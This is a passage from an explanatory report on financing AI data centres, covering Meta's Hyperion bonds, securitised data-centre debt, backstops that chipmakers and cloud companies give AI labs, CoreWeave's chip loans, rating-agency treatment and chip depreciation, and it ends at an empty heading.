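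A vehicle called Sopaipilla Investor issued the $12.5 billion of bonds. Fitch, another rating agency, expected to grade them AA- and S&P gave them a preliminary A+, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. The terms were almost the same as Hyperion's, but Capacity reported that investors were asking for yields above 7 per cent, compared with 6.58 per cent on the Hyperion bonds nine months earlier.

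Meta is expanding Hyperion to five gigawatts at a cost of more than $50 billion and will own the expansion itself rather than use the same structure, Quartz (2026) reports. This could matter to Beignet's bondholders. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that when demand for computing falls, hyperscalers may move work from buildings they rent to buildings they own. At Hyperion, both would be on the same campus.

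### Project loans and securitised debt

Most data centres don't have a guarantee like Meta's. In an ordinary project loan, a developer signs up a tenant, borrows against the lease to pay for construction, and repays the lender from the rent. With a 15-year lease, the rent can pay off most or all of the loan before the tenant can leave. The tenant doesn't record the developer's loan, but it does record its own lease as a liability when the building opens. Because the lease is long, that liability is a fairly good guide to what the tenant will pay.

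The risks are divided differently than in the Hyperion deal. If a tenant with a 15-year lease goes bankrupt in year six, the lender can take the building and look for another tenant. If the tenant moves out when the lease ends, the developer has an empty and possibly outdated building, but the lender may already have its money back. The developer, not the tenant, then bears any loss from falling demand.

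This sort of lending is growing quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will require about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, with debt supplying about 40 per cent. Private credit would provide around $800 billion of the debt, corporate bonds $200 billion, and structured finance $150 billion.

Structured finance for data centres mostly means securitisation. The owner of several finished data centres that are earning rent can put the buildings, or the loans on them, into a vehicle that sells notes to investors and pays them from the combined rent. If one tenant out of many stops paying, the junior notes absorb the loss and the senior noteholders are still paid in full.

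That protection depends on tenants getting into trouble at different times. Many of these vehicles have only a handful of tenants, as GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* points out, and the tenants tend to be the same few cloud companies. (ABS, or asset-backed securities, is the general name for such notes.) The buildings are specialised, with liquid cooling and heavy generators, so it is unclear what else they could be used for. Data centres have also not been through a recession at their present scale. S&P thinks three recessions are likely over 35 years, and it declines to give the notes its top rating.

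A lender that plans to sell a loan on has less reason to check it carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early work by Gete and Mercader that finds signs of this in data-centre mortgages. Similar incentives contributed to the American mortgage crisis of 2008, but those loans went to households, while data-centre loans go to developers with some of the world's richest companies as tenants.

### How much of each project is debt

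| Borrower | Debt as a share of value or cost |
|---|---|
| Meta, using the market value of its shares | 4% |
| Meta, using the book value of its equity | 25% |
| Typical data-centre building | 70–80% |
| El Paso campus | about 89% |
| Hyperion campus | about 90% |

The figures for Meta are from the end of 2025. All the figures are Van Nieuwerburgh's except the one for El Paso, which divides the $12.5 billion of debt by the $14 billion of development costs. The same calculation for Hyperion would give just over 100 per cent, because Beignet borrowed slightly more than the official development budget. Van Nieuwerburgh instead divides by a total investment of about $30 billion. The difference between the budget and the total investment may well be interest, since Beignet has to pay its bondholders about $1.8 billion a year and will not receive any rent until 2029.

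If a typical building lost a fifth of its value, it would still be worth enough to cover its debt. The same fall at Hyperion would wipe out the owners' 10 per cent equity and leave the campus worth less than its debt. Hyperion also has only about $1.12 in cash available for every $1 due to lenders, according to Schmedders (2026) in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Lenders accept these thin margins because they are relying far more on Meta than on the building.

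Meta's debt ratio was low enough that it could have borrowed the money itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that ordinary Meta bonds would have carried an interest rate at least one percentage point lower than Beignet's, saving more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta pays the extra interest through its rent.

### Shared risk or hidden debt?

One argument for these deals is that professional investors chose to buy the bonds and charged for the risk. They charged even more for El Paso, when investors became nervous. The Hyperion buyers may even have charged too much. According to IFR's column, the bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, which would be a gain of about $2.7 billion on the whole issue. The terms are not secret either, since the $45.99 billion appears in the notes to Meta's accounts.

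This view doesn't easily explain why Meta would pay $5 billion more than it needed to. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that keeping the debt out of its accounts protects Meta's credit rating and share price, because the stock market values Meta like a software company and not like an owner of buildings. That only works if enough investors look at the reported debt and skip the notes. Meta's own explanation is flexibility, and it could reasonably pay something for the right to walk away every four years. But if Meta owned the campus, it could also stop using it and sell, and it would bear the same fall in value that the guarantee makes it cover. So I don't think flexibility explains much of the $5 billion.

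Hyperion is also a small part of what Meta has promised. Its first four years of rent are about 7 per cent of the leases Meta had signed but not started in March 2026. Separately, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's non-cancellable contracts, mostly for AI infrastructure, grew from $237.67 billion in March to $454.52 billion in September. Meta did not need a special financing vehicle to keep these leases and contracts out of its reported debt.

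For now, Meta can easily afford Hyperion. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, and at that pace the campus's rent would take a little over 1 per cent of revenue. A pension fund that holds Beignet bonds is therefore relying mainly on Meta's advertising business, and could be repaid in full even if the campus turned out to be a mistake.

### How rating agencies adjust for it

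Rating agencies can adjust a company's reported debt. Moody's adds leases to its measure of debt once they begin, and it expects that measure to rise sharply. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and Microsoft had $662 billion of leases that had not started, up from $231 billion a year before. That was 113 per cent of their existing debt as Moody's measures it, though Moody's will eventually add less than this because it counts the leases' discounted value.

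If Moody's thinks a tenant will probably renew its lease, or will probably have to pay on a guarantee, it can also add the expected cost to the tenant's debt, even if the accounts leave it out. David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, said Hyperion's accounting was "not in line with the expected economics" of the deal, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

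S&P, which Beignet hired to rate the bonds, counts the guarantee as zero because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold, so Meta could leave without paying. But an appraisal made during a boom is a weak guide, because Meta is most likely to leave if AI demand disappoints. Other companies would then be giving up data centres too, and the campus would fetch much less. S&P said it could change its treatment. In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) listed debt-like commitments among the things S&P was watching. When S&P later lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles.

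A stricter count of their debt would be unlikely to threaten the credit ratings of Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon soon, IFR reports, because they started with so little debt. Oracle has much less room, as its rating was two notches above junk (below investment grade) when Moody's published its warning in February.

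## How do chipmakers and cloud companies fund their own customers?

Beignet could borrow $27 billion for Hyperion because lenders trust Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic are renting campuses on a similar scale, but lenders trust them much less. So the companies that sell to the labs have started to back the labs' leases, and sometimes to invest in the labs. Google backs rent that Anthropic owes, and Anthropic buys computing from Google. Nvidia backs rent that OpenAI will owe for buildings it will fill with Nvidia's chips. Critics call this circular financing, meaning that a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it.

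### Why labs need a stronger name on the lease

A developer who signs a 20-year lease with Anthropic gets a tenant whose revenue is growing very fast, but that growth is very little evidence of whether Anthropic will be able to pay its rent in 2040. Nvidia wrote in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that many labs are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". It said they lack the investment-grade borrowing power to secure their own sites, even when customers are waiting.

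*TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Blackstone has told investors Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating straight after its November stock market listing. Until it gets one, lenders will want more interest on debt that depends on Anthropic's rent. On a $5 billion bond issue, each extra percentage point costs $50 million a year. A backstop, a stronger company's promise to pay if the tenant does not, can reduce that cost.

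### Borrowing against AI chips

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, found another way to borrow without strong credit of its own. It signs a customer that promises to pay for several years of computing. A subsidiary then borrows part of the price of the chips, buys them and runs them for that customer. The customer's payments repay the loan in monthly or quarterly instalments over about five years. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips and the subsidiary's other assets.

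CoreWeave, the parent company, also guarantees these loans unconditionally, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Hyperion's bondholders have no general claim on Meta. But CoreWeave's guarantee is worth much less than Meta's would be, because lenders already have first claim on much of CoreWeave's equipment.

CoreWeave owed $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 and had to repay $6.7 billion of it during 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion. It could make those repayments only because its revenue was more than doubling, its customers paid part of their bills in advance, and investors kept lending. In PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, said that CoreWeave was taking on new debt to replace old debt and was close to having to borrow to pay interest.

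Microsoft accounted for about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. This is partly reassuring for a lender because Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, but it could decline to renew its contracts, and it builds its own data centres. CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft should lessen, since no customer made up more than 35 per cent of CoreWeave's contracted work at the end of 2025, compared with 85 per cent a year earlier. Meta had promised CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031. OpenAI is also becoming a large customer, so CoreWeave is shifting some of its reliance from Microsoft to a company that itself needs financial backstops.

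Until 2026, the customer contracts behind CoreWeave's chip loans lasted at least as long as the loans. In August it took out a $2.6 billion loan that matures in about five years, although the contracts behind it average about three years. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, attributes this to "lender confidence in long-term GPU demand" in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026).

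If CoreWeave repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments at 8 per cent interest (my assumption), each instalment is about $650 million. After three years, when the average contract has run out, CoreWeave still owes about $1.16 billion. To recover that, the lenders are relying on customers renewing, on someone else renting chips that are by then three years old, or on CoreWeave finding the money elsewhere. The next section covers how much such chips would fetch.

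Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers. The agreement lasts until 2032, after the new loan matures. Its initial value is $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025, so $6.3 billion would replace spending at that rate for less than two years. That would be enough to cover a gap between customers but not a lasting fall in demand, when Nvidia would be paying for idle chips while its own sales fell.

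### Google's support for Anthropic's leases

Google has backed Anthropic's use of at least three data-centre sites, on different terms each time.

| Site | What Google backs | What Google gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York (2025) | $3.2 billion of lease payments owed by Fluidstack | Warrants for about 14% of the developer, TeraWulf |
| Texas (July 2026) | Four Anthropic leases and the power contracts that go with them | An expected stake of about 20% in the project |
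| Hawesville, Kentucky (November 2026) | Anthropic's rent under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion | A fee from Anthropic and TeraWulf |

TeraWulf, a data-centre developer that also mines bitcoin, has a tenant in New York called Fluidstack, an AI cloud company through which Anthropic rents capacity there (Oladimeji, 2026, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*). Google therefore backs a tenant whose ability to pay depends partly on Anthropic. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*). The price was one cent a share, so TeraWulf's other shareholders in effect gave away a seventh of the company so that TeraWulf could borrow more easily.

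Google's backstop made borrowing easier. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reports more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of bonds. Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds as junk, although at the top of that range, likely in part because the backstop did not start at once. To cover the time before it took effect, Google pledged its warrants (rights to buy TeraWulf shares) to the lenders, according to TeraWulf (2025). But the warrants would have been worth very little if construction had gone badly wrong.

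The Kentucky deal has the same gap. TeraWulf plans to sell about $5 billion of bonds, add $1 billion of its own money and finish the campus in early 2028. Google's backstop starts only when the last data hall is running and ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects to happen in 2028. If all goes to plan, Google could be liable for only a few months of a 20-year lease. The bondholders would bear the construction risk before that and Anthropic's credit risk afterwards.

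Google's promise is worth most to lenders if Anthropic does not get the rating, but even then it has conditions. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, found one in a form of the agreement that TeraWulf filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. For the first six years, Google cannot withdraw from a lease as long as its AI chips (TPUs) can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. Lenders therefore have firmer protection if Anthropic fills the buildings with Google's chips than with Nvidia's or Amazon's.

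The three deals also show that Google carefully limits its promises. In Texas, where the developer borrowed $14 billion through a short-term loan, Google gave only the minimum support that lenders required, according to Quartz. Cape Fear Advisors found that a filing by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $43.8 billion of backstops for data-centre vehicles across all its deals in mid-2026.

The backstops are small for Alphabet, but its total exposure to Anthropic is larger. Anthropic has also promised to buy years of computing from Google, and Google owns shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, Google would have to pay some of Anthropic's rent and would lose a large customer and much of the value of its investment.

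### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The largest backstop covers part of a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is to build on and around a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will rent 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to backstop the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the rest. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI was already an investor in SB Energy, so it will be renting from a company it partly owns.

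Nvidia pays if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus*, Nvidia could then take over the lease, make SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale, or wait for up to a year while covering the project's costs. If the site sold for less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia would owe the difference, as Meta would at Hyperion.

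Nvidia can owe at most $105 billion under its guarantee, down from the roughly $250 billion it had been considering, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Nvidia owes nothing until the buildings are ready. The guarantee then takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, and the exposure shrinks over 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent. An OpenAI failure would therefore cost Nvidia most around 2030 and almost nothing in 2027. Construction lenders still have to consider the risk that OpenAI fails before the guarantee takes effect.

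Nvidia says its guarantee covers "defined portions of lease and power payments", plus a commitment on residual value. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) also describes lease and power payments. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* argues that the guarantee covers only what the buildings are worth, not what OpenAI owes. The $105 billion cap fits Nvidia's description better, because it is more than the buildings would probably cost. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power connections for 4.25 gigawatts of computing would cost roughly $70 billion, though Ohio may cost more than a typical site.

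OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but the promise is weak because Nvidia only has to pay once OpenAI has run out of money or stopped paying. Nvidia might still recover something in a bankruptcy, or if OpenAI's trouble were temporary.

In exchange, Nvidia gets a campus that can use only its chips. It expects $150 to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and several generations of sales over the 20 years. At a gross margin of 70 per cent, one generation at the lower figure would bring in $105 billion of gross profit, the same as the cap. So if OpenAI or its lenders paid for one full generation and OpenAI then failed completely, Nvidia might roughly break even. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that the deal also shuts Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom out of the largest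 campus OpenAI has planned.

Nvidia says it could find another tenant because so many companies use its chips. This is plausible if OpenAI fails by losing customers to a competitor, which would then need more computing. It is much less plausible if demand for AI as a whole disappoints, since other data centres would also be looking for tenants. The exclusivity that makes the deal attractive to Nvidia also narrows the search, because Google and Amazon, two of the richest possible tenants, have their own chips to install. Nvidia could presumably give up the exclusivity to fill the site, but it would then be paying to house a competitor's chips.

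### When the supplier is also a shareholder

Suppliers have also bought shares in the labs. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it, Cape Fear Advisors notes. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents computing to it. AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD's shares, granting it warrants in October 2025 for up to 160 million shares at a cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. They work like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for.

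Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave show money moving in both directions between two companies.

| Who pays | For what | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays CoreWeave | New shares, January 2026 | $2.0 billion |
| Nvidia pays CoreWeave | Computing that CoreWeave cannot sell elsewhere, until 2032 | Initial value of $6.3 billion, only if needed |
| CoreWeave pays Nvidia, directly or through server makers | AI chips | Not published |

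Every AI chip CoreWeave used at the end of 2025 was Nvidia's, because its customers' contracts required it. Much of the $2 billion will therefore probably return to Nvidia as orders. At the prices in the first section, though, $2 billion pays for the equipment in only about 70 megawatts of data centre. CoreWeave already had more than 850 megawatts running and planned to add more than 5 gigawatts by 2030. Most of the money it spends on chips comes from lenders and customers.

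A chipmaker's small investment in a customer can support a much larger order. Suppose a chipmaker buys $2 billion of new shares in a customer, which uses the money as a deposit, borrows $6 billion and orders $8 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales, but $2 billion of that is its own money and $6 billion is from lenders. AI users haven't paid anything yet. If they later pay enough to rent the chips, the lenders get their money back and the order only came ahead of demand. If they don't, the $8 billion of sales overstated demand.

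In that second case the chipmaker has still been paid, and it directly loses only its shares in the customer. The lenders lose more, and the chipmaker's own shareholders can lose even more if they had valued the company as though $8 billion orders would continue.

A guarantee can have the same effect without the supplier paying anything at first. It lets a developer borrow for a building that nobody would otherwise finance, and the supplier then sells chips to fill it. Hong therefore links the Ohio guarantee to worries about artificial demand. Those worries are hard to test because outsiders can't see how many chips OpenAI would have ordered without Nvidia's help.

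### The comparison with Lucent

Equipment makers funded their own customers during the telecoms boom. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, made equipment for telephone and data networks. Many of its newer customers were start-ups that could not borrow cheaply, so Lucent lent them the money to buy its products. By 2000 it had promised about $8 billion of such credit, roughly a quarter of its annual sales.

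One borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. American courts later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before it needed it, which raised Lucent's reported sales and made demand look stronger than it was. In 2009 an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it collapsed.

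Nvidia's promise is larger relative to revenue. The $105 billion cap is about half of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, compared with a quarter for Lucent. But Lucent's profit in 2000 was little more than $1 billion, so its lending promises equaled several years of earnings. Nvidia's profit was about $120 billion, so the full cap would cost it less than one year's earnings at that rate. A bad guarantee could hurt Nvidia's shareholders badly without making the company insolvent.

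The support also takes a different form. Lucent gave customers credit they could spend immediately, and was left with claims on bankrupt start-ups when they failed. Nvidia's guarantee costs it nothing unless OpenAI defaults, in which case Nvidia can take over a site that other companies may want.

The nearest modern equivalent of Lucent's lending is CoreWeave's financing arrangements with the manufacturers of its equipment. Unlike a guarantee, these were already debt, and CoreWeave owed $3.8 billion under them at the end of 2025, with terms of one to three years.

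### How much of the money comes from outside?

Nvidia denies the charge of circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The contract does require OpenAI to pay, but some of OpenAI's money comes from investors, including Nvidia, so the financing could still be circular. A better test is how much of the customer's spending originally came from the supplier.

Anthropic's suppliers have invested in it, but its customers pay it so much that the suppliers are probably not its main source of demand. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was more than that combined $15 billion. Anthropic must now pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing by 2033, and Microsoft's investment could cover at most about 11 per cent of that bill. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic.

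Nvidia expects to sell up to about $600 billion of equipment for OpenAI's use through 2030, which is over $130 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, and that also has to cover staff, electricity and rent. Cloud companies will buy some of the chips and rent them to OpenAI, which spreads the cost over several years, but OpenAI's customers would still have to spend several times what they do now. The orders may prove justified, but they are based on a forecast of demand, and support from suppliers makes it easier to borrow against that forecast.

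CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, said in August 2026 that the company's capacity was sold out. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, put its backlog of orders at $104 billion, about ten times its annual revenue at the time. This is good evidence that the chips are in use, but weaker evidence that people will pay for what the chips produce, because many of CoreWeave's largest customers are AI labs and hyperscalers that are spending ahead of revenue.

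Arun says suppliers have always financed customers, and he calls the practice a flag but "not a red one yet". He worries that the companies have promised to spend far more cash than they have, and that one company's borrowing is often secured by another's future growth. He said this in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic now has enough cash to cover several years of its commitments, so the concern applies more to OpenAI and the neoclouds.

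Arun expects the hyperscalers to cope because they have plenty of cash, and guarantees for other companies are still a small part of what they and the chipmakers have promised. Nvidia says most of its customers find and finance their own sites. The suppliers' help is concentrated on a few labs and neoclouds, the companies a shortfall in AI revenue would hurt most. If OpenAI stopped paying in Ohio, Nvidia would both owe money on the buildings and lose one of its largest chip buyers.

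## What would fail first if AI revenue fell short?

Lenders judge how close a project is to missing a payment by its debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due. With a ratio of 2, a project could lose half its cash and still pay its lenders. Below 1, it has to find money elsewhere or miss a payment. At Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, the ratio is about 1.12.

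### What a ratio of 1.12 means

Hyperion should have $112 for every $100 due to bondholders. If its cash fell by more than 10.7 per cent (12 divided by 112), it couldn't pay them in full.

Hyperion's cash comes from Meta's rent, which doesn't vary with AI sales. The rent would fall in steps if Meta gave up parts of the campus at its lease renewals, which come every four years. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), which relies partly on an analyst's reconstruction of S&P's rating report, describes eleven leases, one for each building. If the rents are equal, giving up one building would cut the cash by 9 per cent and lower the ratio of cash to debt payments to 1.02. Giving up two would lower it to 0.92, leaving 8 cents of every dollar of debt payments uncovered.

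Meta's guarantee should then fill the gap, because the guaranteed amount reportedly stays above the outstanding debt at every renewal date.

A ratio this low is unusual for a project that sells at market prices. MTS gives 1.4 to 1.5 as normal for power plants whose income changes with the price of electricity. It is less unusual for a building with one rich tenant. The rating agency KBRA (2026) calculates an average ratio of 1.14 for the $14 billion of notes that paid for a campus in Michigan that Oracle leases.

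KBRA rates the Michigan notes BBB, four notches below S&P's A+ for Hyperion, although the cushions are almost the same. The agencies use different methods, but most of the gap probably comes from the tenants. Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on both deals, writes in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that the rating of such a bond is, in substance, "a rating of the underlying data center lease." Hyperion is therefore unlikely to fail first, because Meta pays its rent mainly from advertising, and a bad year for AI would not stop those payments.

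### From a missed sales target to an empty building

Suppose an AI lab signs contracts expecting its sales to double next year, but they grow by only a fifth. The trouble could then spread in this order.

| What goes wrong | Who loses first | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| The lab misses its sales plan | The lab's shareholders, and suppliers on short contracts | The lab's cash, or a new share sale |
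| The lab pays less than it promised | Its cloud company | The cloud company's other profits |
| A neocloud can't repay its chip loan | The neocloud's shareholders, then the lenders | Another customer, or Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity |
| A building has no tenant | The owner, then the owner's lenders | A guarantee from Google, Nvidia or Meta, or a new tenant |
| Lenders stop funding new projects | Developers and chipmakers | Hyperscalers that pay for sites themselves |

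An AI lab would probably put off new orders and drop contracts it can leave at short notice before it missed a payment. If Anthropic dropped its SpaceX contract, which it can leave after 90 days, SpaceX would lose that income while Anthropic was still paying everyone else.

If that did not save enough, the lab would ask its suppliers for easier terms. Say it owes a cloud company $10 billion a year and can afford $6 billion. The cloud company could insist on the full amount and push the lab into bankruptcy, but if other customers would pay only $5 billion for the same machines, it does better to accept the $6 billion. The lab then avoids bankruptcy, and the cloud company gets $4 billion a year less than it was owed.

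Amazon, Google or Microsoft could absorb that loss, and the losses would usually spread no further. Oracle could find it harder, because it has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI and a much lower credit rating than the other hyperscalers. *Who is paying for AI?* (Bahure, 2026) reports that the yearly cost of insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default rose from about 40 cents at the start of 2025 to a record $1.98 in April 2026.

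A neocloud has even less room to absorb a shortfall. Arun told PREA Quarterly that CoreWeave's lenders let it run with only $100 million of cash on hand, which would cover about five days of the $6.7 billion it had to repay in 2026. In May, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about $6.65 a year per $100, which Bahure converts into a 42 per cent chance of default within five years. That figure is probably too high, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk, but it shows that investors expected CoreWeave to get into trouble first.

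The lenders to a failed neocloud would be left with its chips. Hepp warns in a Chicago Booth article that nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth, and that several labs failing together would put a lot of chips on the market at once. Broadcom's guarantee on the chips that Anthropic leases would also be weakest then, because Broadcom earns much of its money by building AI chips. Hepp compares this guarantee to those of the bond insurers of the 2000s, which had guaranteed mortgage debt and could not pay when borrowers defaulted.

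A failed neocloud may also leave a data centre empty. The owner could probably find a new tenant in a market like that of March 2026, when vacancy in American data centres was at a record low, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides for Markus' Academy. In a wider slump, the owner would have to rely on a guarantee. Clifford Chance says agencies rate bonds as junk when a hyperscaler's support starts late, is capped or is absent, because bondholders then bear the construction and vacancy risks.

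### How a spending cut can do damage without any default

The event in the last row of the table could easily happen first. A loan for a data centre that opens in 2029 depends on what lenders expect conditions to be like that year, so they can stop lending as soon as their expectations worsen, even if every existing tenant is still paying.

Project lenders usually estimate the cash a building is expected to earn and choose a coverage ratio, according to The Skinny on Wall Street, a finance newsletter. These two numbers set the yearly debt payment the building can support, and the interest rate then determines how much the developer can borrow.

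The developer in the first section borrowed $1.95 billion for a 200-megawatt building and put in $0.65 billion. Over 15 years at 6.5 per cent, the yearly loan payment is $207 million. If the rent must be 1.14 times that payment, it has to be about $236 million. If nervous lenders wanted 8.5 per cent instead, the same rent would support a loan of only $1.72 billion, and the developer would need $0.88 billion of its own money, 35 per cent more than before. Some developers would not have the extra money, and their projects would stop even though no tenant had missed a payment.

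Existing borrowers can fail in the same way. If the customers behind CoreWeave's $2.6 billion chip loan paid every bill and then didn't renew, CoreWeave would still owe more than $1 billion.

Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, argues more broadly that if a few technology giants cut their spending plans, investors could mark down shares, bonds and private loans at once. This could happen because so many of these assets depend on the same companies. Lenders might then refuse to refinance old projects or fund new ones. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning in November 2026.

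Companies that supply the AI boom had already lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. Schmedders says AI bond prices also fell because companies were selling so much new debt. If Hepp is right that losses in AI credit would emerge slowly, the signs would be failed refinancings, delayed projects and gradual write-downs.

A halt would also mean fewer orders for builders and equipment makers, and more orders are now at stake. In a September 2026 revision of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American AI investment will average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, up from 2.8 per cent in the March draft.

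### Chips, leases and bonds last for different times

| Item | Typical life |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 3 to 6 years, in dispute |
| Loan against chips | About 5 years |
| Hyperion lease | 4 years, with renewals up to 20 |
| Ordinary data-centre lease | 10 to 15 years |
| Loan against a data centre | 15 to 30 years |
| Transformers and other power equipment | 30 to 35 years |

A lender is safest when the contract lasts longer than the loan and the asset lasts longer than both. Few AI deals meet both conditions. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and Meta will probably have to replace the data center's chips at least three times before then and decide each time whether it still needs the building.

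Replacing the chips costs far more than the building. A 200-megawatt campus needs about $5.6 billion of equipment, so four sets over 20 years would cost $22.4 billion at today's prices, compared with $2.6 billion for the building and its power works. Because rent is a small part of the tenant's costs, a tenant that still wants the computing is unlikely to leave over the rent. But a landlord can do little to keep a tenant that doesn't want the computing, because even free space would not make the chips worth buying.

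Lenders usually deal with the mismatch by ignoring renewals. According to Clifford Chance, rating agencies give little or no credit for an extension that the tenant can decline, so the bond must be almost fully repaid within the first lease term, commonly 15 years. The firm advises that any right to leave early should come with a fee large enough to cover the debt. KBRA says repayment of the Michigan notes does not depend on Oracle renewing its lease.

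A second mismatch is between short loans and long projects. Developers have often financed construction with a loan of a few years and then replaced it with a longer one, which works only if lenders are willing at that moment. In 2025 Arun worried that too many of these loans would come due together, but by mid-2026 that worry had eased. In some newer deals, a single loan covers both construction and operation, and the hyperscaler starts paying rent even if the power connection is late.

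This mostly helps projects that have a hyperscaler as a tenant. Hepp counts about $250 billion of project and data-centre loans that mature much sooner than the hyperscalers' own bonds, and those borrowers still have to refinance.

### How many years does an AI chip earn money?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. The number of years they choose can determine whether they report a profit or a loss. If the $5.6 billion of equipment earns $1.5 billion a year after running costs, depreciation over six years is $0.93 billion a year, and the owner reports a profit of $0.57 billion. Over three years, depreciation is $1.87 billion a year, and the owner reports a loss of $0.37 billion. The cash is the same in both cases, so the schedule doesn't affect whether the owner can pay its lenders this year. The lenders care about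 whether the equipment will still be earning $1.5 billion in year five.

Hyperscalers mostly depreciate their servers over five or six years. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, which cut its depreciation that year by about $2.9 billion. At the same time, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

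Critics think AI chips have a shorter useful life than companies assume. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that the chips last two to three years, and that large technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Hepp writes that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years. Arun thinks three years is possible, and points out that Nvidia has moved to a new chip design every year, so its best customers keep lowering the value of the chips they own by buying new ones.

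However, owners report that their old chips are still busy. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were in full use, and CoreWeave said the same of Nvidia chips released in 2020. Both companies benefit if investors believe that chips stay useful for a long time, but the claims are plausible because labs want the newest chips for training their largest models, and older ones can still run smaller models or answer simple requests.

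A chip can be in use and still earn too little to cover the loan against it, so someone counting idle chips would miss the problem. In an invented example, a $30,000 chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 60 cents an hour to run, so it earns about $12,300 a year. The owner borrowed $21,000 against it for five years at 8 per cent and pays about $5,300 a year. If the rent falls to 80 cents, the owner should keep the chip running because it still earns 20 cents an hour. But that is only about $1,750 a year, a third of the loan payments.

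The fact that old chips are still busy is better evidence that chips have a long working life than that they can support five years of loan payments. It also comes from a time when computing was scarce. In a glut, customers could move to newer chips that do the same work with less electricity, and older ones would lose their value quickly. The loans are therefore most at risk from short chip lives in the same conditions that would cause labs to miss their payments.

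### Is there a shortfall now?

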